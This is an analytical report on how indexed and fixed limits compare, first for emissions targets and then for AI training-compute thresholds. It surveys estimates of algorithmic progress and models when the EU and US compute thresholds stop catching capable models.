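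Because CO2 stays in the atmosphere for a long time, Newell and Pizer also treat the damage per tonne as constant over the range of cuts that governments consider. On that assumption, a carbon tax does better than both fixed and indexed limits. They compare the limits anyway because few governments have been willing to adopt the tax.

They then estimated the two sides of the rule for 19 high-emitting countries from past emissions and GDP. Dividing the variation in GDP by the variation in baseline emissions, and again by the correlation between them, gives a figure of 0.9 for South Korea, 1.1 for the United States, 1.4 for China, 2.6 for India, 3.9 for France and 4.0 for Japan. The regulator multiplies this by the ratio of the limit to baseline emissions, and indexing wins if the result is below about 2. Nine of the 19 countries are below 2 before the multiplication, so an intensity target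 suits them however strict it is. For the other ten it depends on the size of the cut. Japan should index only if it intends to cut emissions by more than half, and India only if it intends to cut them by more than about 23%. (One worked example in the paper has this the wrong way round, but the formula and the note to the country table agree.)

### Different data, different answers

With damage per tonne held constant, Newell and Pizer's condition is the same as Sue Wing and colleagues', so we can convert one set of results into the other and compare them. A third set comes from Branger and Quirion's *Price versus Quantities versus Indexed Quantities* (2014), which tests a model with uncertain abatement costs, emissions and GDP on seven regions. Like Newell and Pizer, they found that a tax beat both kinds of limit everywhere. The table assumes a cap 5% below baseline. At that level, full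 indexation beats a fixed cap if the best degree of indexation is above 0.5.

| Country | Best degree implied by Newell and Pizer | Best degree in Sue Wing and colleagues, forecasts for 2000 | Better limit in Branger and Quirion |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | about 1.0 | 0.35 | Intensity target |
| China | about 0.8 | 0.28 | Intensity target |
| Canada | about 0.9 | 0.22 | Not covered |
| Mexico | about 0.8 | 0.37 | Not covered |
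| Japan | about 0.3 | 0.10 | Fixed cap |

Japan is the only case on which all three agree. For Europe, Branger and Quirion prefer a fixed cap, while the forecasts that Sue Wing and colleagues used support an intensity target.

The choice of data seems to account for much of this. Sue Wing and colleagues ran a second test with actual emissions and GDP, as if 14 countries had set limits for 1980, 1990 and 1999 using the figures available a few years earlier. An intensity target was clearly better in 31 of the 42 cases, and a fixed cap was clearly better in 6. Marschinski and Edenhofer (2010) explain in *Revisiting the Case for Intensity Targets* why such results can mislead. Emissions and GDP often rise together over time, so the raw figures are closely correlated. The benefit of indexing depends on whether they depart from their forecasts together, and that correlation is weaker and harder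 to estimate. Newell and Pizer's estimates of it ranged from 0.01 to 0.74.

The best degree of indexing, h, is also unstable. When Sue Wing and colleagues repeated their forecast test for 2010 instead of 2000, the best h fell from 0.37 to 0.01 for Mexico and rose from 0.71 to 1.37 for OECD Europe. An h above 1 means that the limit should move by more than GDP does. Laws that fixed h using the first set of forecasts would have been badly wrong in both places.

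Marschinski and Edenhofer imagine that in 2000 China, India and Russia each promised to keep their 2010 emissions at the level forecast in 1999, a target meant to require no abatement. They then compare those forecasts with the figures available in 2009.

The old forecast for China was about 30% too low for both emissions and GDP. A cap would have forced China to cut more than 2 billion tonnes of CO2, while an intensity target would have required almost no cuts, as intended. This is the strongest case for indexing in any of these papers, and China is the country that uses it.

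For India, the forecast was slightly too high for emissions but 21% too low for GDP. A cap would have left India with 49 million tonnes of spare allowance, while an intensity target would have left it with 433 million. For Russia, GDP exceeded the forecast by much more than emissions did. A cap would have required a cut of 187 million tonnes, while an intensity target would have given Russia a surplus of about 1 billion. Climate negotiators call such a surplus "hot air" because, under international trading, a country can sell it without having cut emissions.

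### How much is there to gain?

*Optimal intensity targets for emissions trading under uncertainty* (Jotzo and Pezzey, 2005) gives the most optimistic estimate. It simulated a global trading treaty for 2020 with 18 regions, in which uncertainty about cost made governments less willing to accept strict targets. With the best degree of indexation for each country, governments faced less risk of a very high bill and agreed to tighter targets, so the treaty achieved as much as 20% more abatement than with absolute caps. The best degree varied greatly, from partial indexation in most developing countries to more than one-to-one in some advanced ones. Plain intensity targets also improved the overall result, but by less and not in every case.

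So the full 20% requires each country to know its own best degree and the treaty to specify it. Those conditions are hard to meet, given how far the estimates in the table above disagree.

Others think there is little to gain from indexing a target. Quirion (2005), in *Does uncertainty justify intensity emission caps?*, modelled limits proportional to a firm's output and found that in most plausible cases either a price on emissions or an absolute cap was better. The difference between the absolute and proportional caps was typically very small. Newell and Pizer attribute part of their disagreement with him to his choice of index. His limit follows baseline emissions, which a regulator cannot observe, whereas real proposals have to use a stand-in such as GDP.

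Marschinski and Edenhofer calculate that an intensity target leaves at least √(1 − r²) of the original uncertainty, where r is the correlation between surprises in emissions and in GDP. With a correlation of 0.5, the target removes at most 13% of the uncertainty, and with 0.75 it removes at most 34%. As a rule of thumb, a full intensity target adds uncertainty when the correlation is below about 0.5. If the correlation is close to zero, the variance can easily double.

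Marschinski and Edenhofer also find a problem with permit trading between countries with intensity targets and countries with caps. When a country with an intensity target buys a permit, it can produce more, and the extra output raises its own limit. It will therefore pay more for permits than they are worth to a country with a cap, and total emissions rise whenever it is a net buyer. They conclude that absolute caps are the more robust choice for a cautious government. Countries that want to smooth their costs can save unused permits for later years or borrow from future ones, which reduces the overall swings in abatement without anyone having to estimate a correlation.

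That conclusion is reasonable for a rich country with a working permit market and fairly predictable growth. It is less persuasive for a country like China in 2000, whose growth forecast was so wrong that a cap would have been unbearable or, more likely, ignored.

Pizer (2005), in *Climate Policy Design under Uncertainty*, supports intensity targets, but not as protection against short-term economic swings. He argues that technology improves faster when the economy is growing, so intensity may be harder to reduce in a slump, and permit prices could jump just when firms can least afford it. In the German simulation, however, the price under the intensity target fell from $148 to $122 with low growth, because in the MIT model slower growth also lowers emissions per unit of GDP. Which result holds depends on whether a recession mainly idles dirty factories or delays the building of clean ones.

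Pizer values intensity targets for how they frame the next decision. The Bush target for 2012 worked out to 150 tons per million dollars of GDP, equivalent to 2,173 million tons in total. But people expect a government to show progress by lowering its headline number, and a ratio can fall while emissions rise, so opponents of deep cuts may accept a ratio more readily than a tonnage. For emissions trading, he suggests applying the intensity target to a GDP forecast covering perhaps ten years and then fixing the resulting tonnages. The limit then no longer responds to actual GDP, so its degree of indexation is 0.

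## How fast is the compute needed for a given capability falling?

A compute threshold goes out of date as fast as algorithms improve, so revising or indexing one requires an estimate of that speed. Published estimates range from less than 2 times a year to about 60 times a year, where "3 times a year" means that the training compute needed for a given capability falls to a third each year. Some of the spread is noise, and the rest arises because researchers use "algorithmic progress" to mean several different things.

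### Two ways to measure the gain

The most direct method is to choose a level of capability, such as a certain score on a set of tests, and find the training compute of the first model that reached it. Researchers then look for later models that matched the score with less compute, and keep each one that set a new low. The slope of a line through these record holders, with compute plotted on a logarithmic scale against time, gives the rate of decline. If the first model took 10^25 FLOP and the match that used the least compute two years later took 10^24, the requirement fell by a factor of about 3.2 per year. This rate measures catch-up progress, the fall in the compute that later developers need to match a capability others have already reached.

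Researchers can instead hold compute fixed and measure how much more capable models become each year. How the two measures relate depends on how steeply capability rises with compute. If ten times the compute produces only a slightly better model, an algorithm that yields the same improvement without extra compute counts as a tenfold reduction in the compute needed, so a large reduction can correspond to a small gain in capability.

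Catch-up progress determines how soon a developer can match today's best models without crossing a fixed threshold, and the gain at a fixed budget determines how capable the best model just below the threshold becomes.

### Pre-training, 2012 to 2023

Most later work starts from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues' *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). They collected more than 200 evaluations, from 2012 to 2023, of how well language models predicted text from two standard sources, Wikitext and the Penn Treebank. They fitted scaling laws that allow for algorithms improving over time, which separates the effect of better methods from the effect of scale. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) likens this approach to how economists estimate productivity, as the output growth that input growth does not explain.

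The compute needed for a given score halved about every 8 months, with a 95% confidence interval of around 5 to 14 months. That is a fall by a factor of about 2.8 a year, which people usually round to 3. Growth in compute contributed even more than this fall to the improvement in models over the period.

The estimate covers only pre-training, so it leaves out gains from later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It also assumes that every laboratory had equally good methods at any given date. Its lead author, Anson Ho, has since called this assumption clearly false in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a 2026 review for Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. Parker Whitfill argued that the assumption could bias the result in either direction, and that true growth might be as much as nine times slower. With updated data, the confidence interval now runs from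 1.5 to 64 times a year.

### One scale for many benchmarks

Models now get close to the maximum score on most benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) within a year or two of the benchmark's release, which leaves little time to measure how the compute needed for a given score falls. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by combining 38 benchmarks into a single scale of capability. It assumes that a model's score depends on the gap between the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty, and estimates both from 1,324 scores from 179 models. On this scale, OpenAI's GPT-4 of March 2023 is at 1.60 and its GPT-5 of 2025 is at 2.65. The most capable models improved by about 0.55 units a year.

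They related capability to compute with the equation

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

where k measures how much capability rises with compute, and b measures the quality of the algorithms and data. Estimating k requires models of different sizes trained in the same way. The three generations of Meta's LLaMA models with suitable data, at four models each, gave an average k of 0.168, so ten times the compute adds about 0.39 units. Among models at the frontier of capability, b rose by about 0.297 units a year. A year of better algorithms and data was therefore worth e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6 times the compute.

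With compute held fixed, the same progress adds about 0.3 units a year. At that pace, a developer could go from GPT-4's level to GPT-5's in about three and a half years.

The weak point of the estimate is k, which measures how much capability extra compute adds. Using k from LLaMA 2 alone, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 4 a year. The original LLaMA gives a factor of 5, and LLaMA 3.1 gives 20. With the confidence intervals included, the range runs from 1 to 50. LLaMA 3.1 has a low k, so the equation attributes a larger saving to algorithms. Ho, Denain and colleagues are suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 result but found no good reason to exclude it.

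The paper also checks its estimate by comparing models of similar capability. It divides the capability scale into overlapping bands 0.3 units wide, finds the first model in each band, and tracks later models in that band that used less compute than any before them. In the ten bands with enough models, the compute needed fell by a factor of 2 to 400 a year, with a median of about 10. The factor was 2 in both of the most capable bands, but they contain so few models that this is weak evidence about whether catching up is slower near the frontier.

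Differences in how efficiently companies use compute can easily distort this check. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used around a fifth of the training compute. The gap reflects xAI's less efficient use of compute, but the check would treat it as a fivefold fall in one month, which compounds to 5^12, or about 244 million times, a year. Ho, Denain and colleagues trust their main method slightly more for this reason.

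### Catching up since 2023

Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on AI risk, thinks the direct comparison should have been their main method, because it uses more models than the twelve from which they estimated k. In MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), he applied the direct method to models released from 2023 to 2025. He took estimates of training compute from Epoch AI's database and scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For every fifth point on the index, he drew a line through the models that reached at least that score with less compute than any earlier model had.

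The rates ranged from 2× to about 30,000× a year, with a median of 16×. When Scher weighted each line by how reliable he judged it, the average was 57×, which he rounds to 60×. Allowing for other evidence, he expected a lower rate of 20× for the following year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×.

The figure of 60 times a year depends heavily on the line at a score of 45, which gives the rate of 30,000. Without that line, the same weights give about 25 times a year. The line spans less than seven months and starts with Grok 3, which xAI trained with a lot of compute. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched the score about a week later with much less. The line stays steep without Grok 3, but seven months is a short time for estimating an annual rate.

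To test the result, Scher compared two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, took about a tenth of the compute to train, and was more capable. This implies that the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of 40 or more per year. But Qwen3 reasons at length before it answers, so it generates far more words. Each word costs about the same to generate as with Qwen2.5, so Qwen3 is more expensive to run, which offsets part of the saving in training.

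A critic of the analysis argued that Grok 3 and Meta's largest LLaMA 3.1 model drove the result, because both companies had used compute to make up for inefficient methods. Scher reran the numbers without them and got a weighted average of 44 times a year and the same median of 16. The critic withdrew the claim but maintained that the method overstates progress, because developers increasingly tune models to popular benchmarks, test questions leak into training data, and newer models are more likely to use extra compute when answering.

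Scher considers the cost of answering minor for catastrophic risk, because a single dangerous task costs little compared with what a malicious group could spend. That is a fair reply about danger, but it is weaker support for the claim that algorithms have improved, since a model that thinks for longer still uses more compute, when answering instead of during training.

Tuning to benchmarks may be a fairly small problem. Ho, Denain and colleagues compared models' capabilities on benchmarks that AI companies report in their publicity with those on benchmarks they leave out. Models scored 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks, equal to less than three months of progress at the frontier, and the difference was not statistically significant.

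Scher's data mostly cover pre-training alone, while California's law also counts compute used in later stages. Scher thinks those stages added less than 10% for nearly all of these models, but names Grok 4 as an exception. If developers move more of their compute into later stages, the total that California counts will fall more slowly than Scher's figures suggest.

The two sides' forecasts were closer than their argument implied. Both started from V3.2-Exp, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that scored 65.9 on the index in September 2025 after a training run of about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Scher predicted that a year later, the least compute used to train a model scoring at least 65 would be about 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP, a twentieth as much. The critic predicted 3 × 10^23, about a thirteenth. Both forecasts came due at the end of September 2026, and checking them requires reliable compute figures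 for the past year's models, which developers often do not publish.

### Gains that need scale

The rates above assume that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of compute in a small training run as in a large one. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tests that assumption. The 2024 estimate by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues implies that pre-training became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, and the paper looks for the inventions that produced this gain.

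Researchers trained small models, changed one component at a time, and measured how much compute each version needed to predict text equally well. Most changes reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of 2. Together they reduced it by a factor of 7.9 compared with an LSTM, the design that most language models used before 2017. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7, so the improvements overlap, and combining published claims about individual inventions exaggerates the total.

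The results changed when they compared LSTMs with the Transformer, the 2017 design behind nearly all current language models, across training runs of different sizes. To reach a low standard of prediction, the Transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute, and to reach a higher standard it needed a twenty-ninth. Extending the trend to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, they estimated that the Transformer would need 352 times less compute.

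The benefit of one other change grew with scale. Developers had been making their models too large for the amount of data they trained on, and in 2022 researchers at DeepMind published a better balance, known as Chinchilla scaling. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that it made compute use 3.7 times as efficient on a 2023 budget, compared with 2.6 times for the improvements that help equally at any scale.

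| Source of the gain, 2012–2023 | Saving in compute at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP | Does it grow with scale? |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early Transformer | 352 times | Yes |
| Better balance of model size and data (Chinchilla) | 3.7 times | Yes |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6 times | No |
| Total | about 3,360 times | |

The two changes that grow with scale account for 88% of the total in logarithmic terms. The total is equivalent to about 2.1 times a year. It leaves a factor of 6.5 unexplained, which may come from better data, smaller inventions or errors in the extrapolation.

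Gundlach and colleagues suggest that measured algorithmic progress may have followed the growth of compute, which rose about 4.1-fold a year for notable models, rather than the passage of time. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM widens with scale. If every developer had switched to Transformers in 2018 and then invented nothing else, but had kept training larger models, comparing each year's models with LSTMs would still have shown rapid algorithmic progress. The measured rate therefore depends on the baseline. In one of their examples, the same series of models improves by 63% a year relative to LSTMs and not at all relative to ordinary Transformers.

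In his Epoch AI review, Ho gives this argument a good deal of weight but notes that it relies on a long extrapolation. The LSTM experiments stopped below 10^17 FLOP, about five orders of magnitude short of the 2023 budget. He also notes that models have recently improved a lot without much growth in training compute, which better data would explain more easily than scale.

### What this means for small training runs

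If the gains depend on scale, people with little compute have benefited much less from a decade of research. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that a run of about 10^16 FLOP may have become only 20 times more efficient, less than the roughly 32-fold gain from hardware over ten years. Large developers' runs became thousands of times more efficient. On this account, a student with one chip will not soon be able to match what frontier developers could do a few years ago.

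But the small runs in these experiments are far below any legal threshold. The A100 chip described earlier performs 10^16 FLOP in about half a minute. A training run of 10^24 or 10^25 FLOP is large by comparison, and its developer already gets the full benefit of Transformers and Chinchilla scaling. Scale dependence is therefore more reassuring about hobbyists than about well-funded companies that stay just under a threshold.

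It also cannot explain Scher's lines, because his models all date from 2023 or later, after both large changes that Gundlach and colleagues identified. If two developers use the same methods, the one with less compute gets the weaker model, however steeply capability rises with scale. When a later, smaller run matches an earlier, larger one, either the later developer had some other advantage, such as better data, a newer method, help from a stronger model or more compute when running the model, or the earlier developer wasted compute. The criticism by Gundlach and colleagues therefore weakens the historical figure of 3 times a year much more than the recent estimates of catch-up progress.

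An appendix to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes an extreme version of the argument, in which better algorithms raise capability only while there is enough training compute to exploit them. If compute stood still, capability would eventually stop rising. A cap on the largest runs would then slow the progress that makes a threshold out of date. According to the same appendix, however, researchers with a fixed amount of compute would have more reason to look for methods that suit small runs, as academic groups already do to some extent. The past bias towards large scale may partly reflect what the richest laboratories wanted to find.

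### Data, distillation and other gains

In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), the researcher Beren Millidge argues that most of the improvement that compute does not explain came from better training data, and he objects to calling it "algorithmic progress". Early developers used raw text from the web, while later ones filter it heavily, pay experts to write more, and generate synthetic data with other models. But Millidge thinks algorithms themselves have recently begun to contribute more, citing reinforcement learning and new designs from DeepSeek and Google.

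For each year from 2019 to 2025, Patel and Han (2026, *Pretraining progress is mostly data*) chose one published recipe for building a model and one public collection of text, then trained models on different combinations of the two. At 10^19 FLOP, about nine hours on an A100 at full speed, the 2025 data cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12 compared with the 2019 data, and the 2025 recipe cut it by a factor of 3.7 compared with the 2019 recipe. Using both cut it by a factor of about 15 over the six years, or 1.57 a year, well short of the 44 that multiplying the separate gains would suggest.

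They give several reasons why their rate is below the usual 3. Their runs were too small for some inventions to help, they tested on fairly easy questions, and they left out synthetic data and better ways of dividing text into units for the model. They also suspect that careful data selection matters less for large models, which have room to learn from mediocre text too. And the gains from better filtering of the same web pages must eventually run out.

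The most detailed attempt to pull the different gains apart is *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a February 2026 post on the forum LessWrong. Its author, who disclaims any expertise in training models, separates:

- improvements to the core learning method, worth perhaps 10 times in total since 2018, apart from the Transformer itself;
- inventions that let a model handle much longer texts, which are important but hard to put a number on;
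- engineering that makes a particular set of chips run the training faster;
- better data, including data that other models generate;
- new abilities, such as lengthy reasoning or handling images, that do not amount to doing the same thing with less compute.

These distinctions matter for a legal threshold measured in operations. Engineering that keeps chips busier lets a developer finish a training run sooner and pay less, but the run still uses the same number of operations. An estimate based on the cost of training would include this gain and overstate how quickly a FLOP threshold goes out of date.

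In the post's own example, cost fell much more than the FLOP count. Nanochat, a small open program for training a language model, matches OpenAI's GPT-2 of 2019 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training it costs about $73, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2, a drop by a factor of about 600 in seven years. The post roughly attributes a factor of 6 to cheaper hardware, 2.5 to engineering, 5 to better learning methods and 8 to better data. Only the last two reduce the FLOP count. Together they reduce it by a factor of 40, or about 1.7 a year, which is close to what Patel and Han measured at a similarly modest level of capability. Because the split is a guess, this agreement is weak evidence at most.

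Several readers disputed the author's categories. One argued that reinforcement learning and similar methods do count as efficiency, because a small model trained with them can match a larger one trained without them. That seems right for catch-up progress, which depends only on how little compute a later developer needs. Another reader counted more than forty inventions, while Gundlach and colleagues had tested only a handful. Their paper stops at 2023, and they acknowledge that newer scaling methods and reinforcement learning may bring further gains that depend on scale.

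Distillation, which means training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, also makes the fall harder to measure. In an early example cited in Ho's Epoch AI review, DistilBERT kept 97% of the capability of Google's BERT with 3% of the compute, but that 3% leaves out the compute used to train BERT. Ho, Denain and colleagues excluded distilled models from their main estimate for this reason, although including them only changed the result from a sixfold to a fivefold fall per year. Scher kept them in because real developers will use whatever models they can get. Including them is better for measuring how fast a capability spreads, but the result then depends on someone having first trained a more capable model and on others having access to it.

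### Which rate to use

Research from the second half of 2026 has not replaced the older estimates of the overall rate. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) still uses the pre-training estimate, which is based on data to 2023. It pools this with three other estimates, including one that the compute needed for image recognition halved every 9 months (confidence interval 4 to 25 months). It also cites as support the falling cost of running models, which gives a similar rate after allowing for cheaper hardware. That support is weaker if the LessWrong post is right that this cost is falling mainly because ever better large models are distilled into small ones, since two different processes would then have produced similar rates by coincidence.

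*The Closing Window* (August 2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, uses a range of 3- to 60-fold a year for the fall in compute needed for a given capability. It warns that regulators will have to lower any threshold intended to catch dangerous models, and that such models could eventually be trained on clusters too small to monitor.

Ho's own best guess, which tries to include all stages of training, is that the compute needed falls by a factor of about 10 a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. He calls the evidence "pretty shoddy" and expects his estimate to change. As evidence for a fall of several-fold a year, he compares two OpenAI models that used about the same amount of training compute. The newer one, gpt-oss-20b, does much better than GPT-3 on a broad test of knowledge, which he converts to a factor of 2 to 5 a year.

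The compute needed for a capability near the current frontier could defensibly be said to fall by a factor of 3 to 20 a year, and 10 is a reasonable central estimate. The figure of 60 relies too much on a few steep trend lines to be the central estimate. The rates below 3 come from small experiments or from pre-training alone, so they probably understate what a well-funded developer can now do.

If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of r each year, a tenfold cut takes 1 ÷ log10(r) years. The EU's threshold and the American states' also differ by a factor of ten.

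| Rate per year | Where it comes from | Stated range | Time for a tenfold cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 times | Patel and Han, small pre-training runs, 2019–2025 | 1.5–1.65 | about 5 years |
| 2.1 times | Gundlach and colleagues, pre-training, 2012–2023 | none given | 3.1 years |
| 3 times | Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, pre-training, 2012–2023 | 1.5–64 (updated) | 2.1 years |
| 6 times | Ho, Denain and colleagues, main method | 1–50 | 1.3 years |
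| 10 times | Ho's best guess, all training | 2–50 | 1 year |
| 16 times | MIRI, median line, 2023–2025 | 2–30,000 across lines | 10 months |
| 20 times | MIRI, overall expectation | 2–200 | 9 months |
| 60 times | MIRI, weighted average, 2023–2025 | 2–30,000 across lines | 7 months |

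## Which models does a fixed compute threshold now miss, and which does it catch?

A fixed compute threshold can miss capable models as better algorithms reduce the compute needed to train them, and it can also catch unremarkable models as budgets grow. The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP has had both problems. The American states' threshold of 10^26 FLOP has so far mostly had the first.

### When a capability drops below the threshold

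Suppose that on 1 January 2026 a developer uses 10^26 FLOP to train the first model with some dangerous skill. If the compute needed for that skill falls by a factor of r each year, a developer t years later needs 10^26 ÷ r^t FLOP. Once r^t reaches 10, a developer can train a model with the skill without crossing the EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold. The table applies the rates from the previous section. Its last column gives the effective compute, in January 2026 terms, of a 10^25 FLOP run two years later.

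| Fall in compute needed per year | FLOP needed on 1 January 2027 | When 10^25 FLOP is enough | Effective compute of a 10^25 run in January 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 times | 6.3 × 10^25 | late 2030 | 2.6 × 10^25 |
| 2.1 times | 4.8 × 10^25 | February 2029 | 4.4 × 10^25 |
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10^25 | February 2028 | 9 × 10^25 |
| 6 times | 1.7 × 10^25 | April 2027 | 3.6 × 10^26 |
| 10 times | 1.0 × 10^25 | January 2027 | 1 × 10^27 |
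| 20 times | 5.0 × 10^24 | October 2026 | 4 × 10^27 |
| 60 times | 1.7 × 10^24 | July 2026 | 3.6 × 10^28 |

At the rates that looked defensible, 3 to 20 times a year, the EU's threshold stops reliably covering the skill between nine months and about two years after it first appears. These are the earliest dates at which an efficient developer could train a model with the skill below the threshold, and many developers will keep using more compute than they need. The last row also gives a reason to doubt that a rate of 60 could continue for long, because a 10^25 run in 2028 would then be equivalent to a larger run than anyone is likely to have carried out by that date.

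The state laws stop covering the skill much sooner, because they apply only above 10^26 FLOP. A developer who needs 10% less compute is no longer covered, and requirements fall that much in about five weeks if they drop threefold a year, or about two and a half weeks if they drop tenfold. A skill that first appears in a larger run stays covered for longer. At the tenfold rate, each additional factor of ten in the first run's compute adds a year.

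### Models below 10^25 that match older ones above it

Developers seldom publish their training compute, so most comparisons depend on estimates. Epoch AI keeps a list of models that probably took at least 10^25 FLOP. It estimates their compute from the chips and training time used, from the number of parameters and the amount of data, or, when those are unknown, from test scores. It rates only 9 of its 33 estimates as high-precision.

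Epoch tested its score-based method on models with known compute, and the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Meta's Llama 3 70B took 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP but scored like a model trained with 2.0 × 10^25, about as much as GPT-4. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B took 7.9 × 10^24 and scored like one trained with 1.5 × 10^25. Their scores would place both above the EU's threshold, although gaps of this size are not far outside the method's usual error.

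DeepSeek provides clearer cases, and none of its models is on Epoch's list.

| Model above 10^25 FLOP | Estimated FLOP | Model below 10^25 FLOP | Estimated FLOP | How they compare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 4 × 10^24 | About 39% against 71.5% on GPQA |
| OpenAI's o1, 2024 | 4 × 10^25 (speculative) | DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 4 × 10^24 | Close on some benchmarks |
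| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | 3.4 × 10^25 | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, September 2025 | 3.8 × 10^24 | Among the first to reach 45 on the Artificial Analysis index, against 65.9 |

GPQA is a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. The GPT-4 figure comes from the researchers who created the test in 2023. The compute estimates for R1 and o1 come from Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), which assumes that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o with relatively little additional compute.

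Comparing R1 with o1 is most informative, because both models reason at length before answering and were released within months of each other. GPT-4 does not reason at length first, so some of R1's lead over it comes from using more compute to answer, though Scher's point that this extra compute matters little for misuse applies here too.

Distillation extends the problem to much smaller models. A 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 trained on R1's outputs scored 49.1% on GPQA, still above GPT-4. It scored 92.8% on MATH, a set of competition problems, compared with R1's 97.3%, but fell further behind on the harder AIME mathematics contest, with 55.5% against 79.8%. Epoch warns that distilled models may do well on a few popular tests and less well in general, and it doubts that a model a hundred times smaller than its teacher could keep the same broad abilities. Narrow skills seem to survive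 distillation better, which is a problem for laws concerned with a few particular dangers.

Some capable models from American companies probably fall below the threshold too. Epoch thinks OpenAI's o1-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini do, given their small size. Missing these matters less, because OpenAI has obligations for its larger models anyway.

### The open-weight models of 2026

Anyone can download and run an open-weight model because its developer publishes the parameters. This makes its training compute easier to estimate, but a model the threshold misses is hard to deal with later because nobody can recall the copies.

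DeepSeek's *Towards Highly Efficient Million-Token Context Intelligence* (2026) describes two such models, V4-Pro and V4-Flash. Both activate only some of their parameters for each token, the unit of text a model reads. V4-Pro has 49 billion active parameters out of 1.6 trillion, and V4-Flash has 13 billion out of 284 billion. DeepSeek pre-trained each on more than 32 trillion tokens.

Training takes roughly 6 FLOP per active parameter per token, which gives about 9.4 × 10^24 FLOP for V4-Pro (6 × 49 billion × 32 trillion) and 2.5 × 10^24 for V4-Flash. V4-Pro would have reached the EU's threshold with about 34 trillion tokens, or with 6% more compute from later stages of training. Because its token count is given only as "more than 32 trillion", it could be on either side of the threshold. V4-Flash used about a quarter of the threshold, so it is much more clearly below it.

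Other studies estimate how many months open-weight models trail the best closed ones. Epoch AI found an average gap of four months since January 2026 on its index of overall capability, similar in size to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. On cyber skills, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, six to seven months behind. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) put the earlier GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind. The American government's testing centre, CAISI, agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model at cyber tasks when it came out, but judged it significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

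In October 2026, Epoch reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. These laws are concerned with this sort of ability, but it is not clear that a threshold would have missed the model. Epoch's list, which stops in mid-2025, includes two earlier GLM models that Z.ai trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. A model can trail the most capable models by six months and still take more than 10^25 FLOP to train.

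### Why GPT-5 took less compute than GPT-4.5

Until 2025, each new generation of OpenAI's GPT models took more training compute than the one before, with roughly a 100-fold increase for each whole version number. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that GPT-5, released in August 2025, very likely took less than GPT-4.5, released that February. GPT-5 still outperformed GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks, such as coding and search.

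Developers had typically used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Around September 2024, they found ways to teach models to reason that made additional post-training compute much more effective. Tripling post-training compute now improved models at least as much as tripling pre-training compute. Epoch estimates that this cut the pre-training compute needed for a given performance by roughly a factor of ten. In its illustration, a model with $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training using the new methods performs as well as one with $200 million and $2 million using the old methods. The estimate relies on limited data and varies with the benchmark.

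OpenAI could in principle have applied the same methods to GPT-4.5, but Epoch thinks the company lacked the time, because experiments on a larger model are slower, good post-training data takes time to collect, and Anthropic's models were ahead at coding. Many people had also found GPT-4.5 disappointing, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, and some had taken it as evidence that scaling had stopped working.

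GPT-5 probably still took more than 10^25 FLOP, enough to cross the EU's threshold, so it is more relevant to the 10^26 threshold in the American laws. Epoch notes that most state-of-the-art models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times GPT-4's compute, or about 6 × 10^25 FLOP by its estimate. California's law would have missed most of them if it had been in force then. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used more compute without clearly beating its rivals' best models.

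Epoch expected this to be temporary. By one estimate, developers were increasing post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training compute that started at 1% of pre-training compute would match it in eight months, and further growth would then require much larger training runs. A threshold that counts all stages of training would then start to catch models that rely on the new methods. It may still miss compute used outside the main training run, such as when a larger model writes training data for a smaller one.

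### How many models the threshold catches

The number of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has grown quickly. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) uses Epoch's data to count 4 in 2023, 24 by the end of 2024 and about 30 in April 2025. Epoch listed 33 in mid-2025 and could not rule out another 22, though it thought they were below the threshold. Epoch does not count variants built on the same training run separately, so the number of products is higher.

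Many of these models are not at the frontier. Eleven of the 33, including GPT-4 itself, took no more compute than Epoch's estimate for GPT-4. The list includes Inflection-2, at 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP, and Saudi Aramco's Metabrain, at 1.1 × 10^25, but not DeepSeek-R1. Three others are video generators, and it is unclear whether the EU would treat them as general-purpose models.

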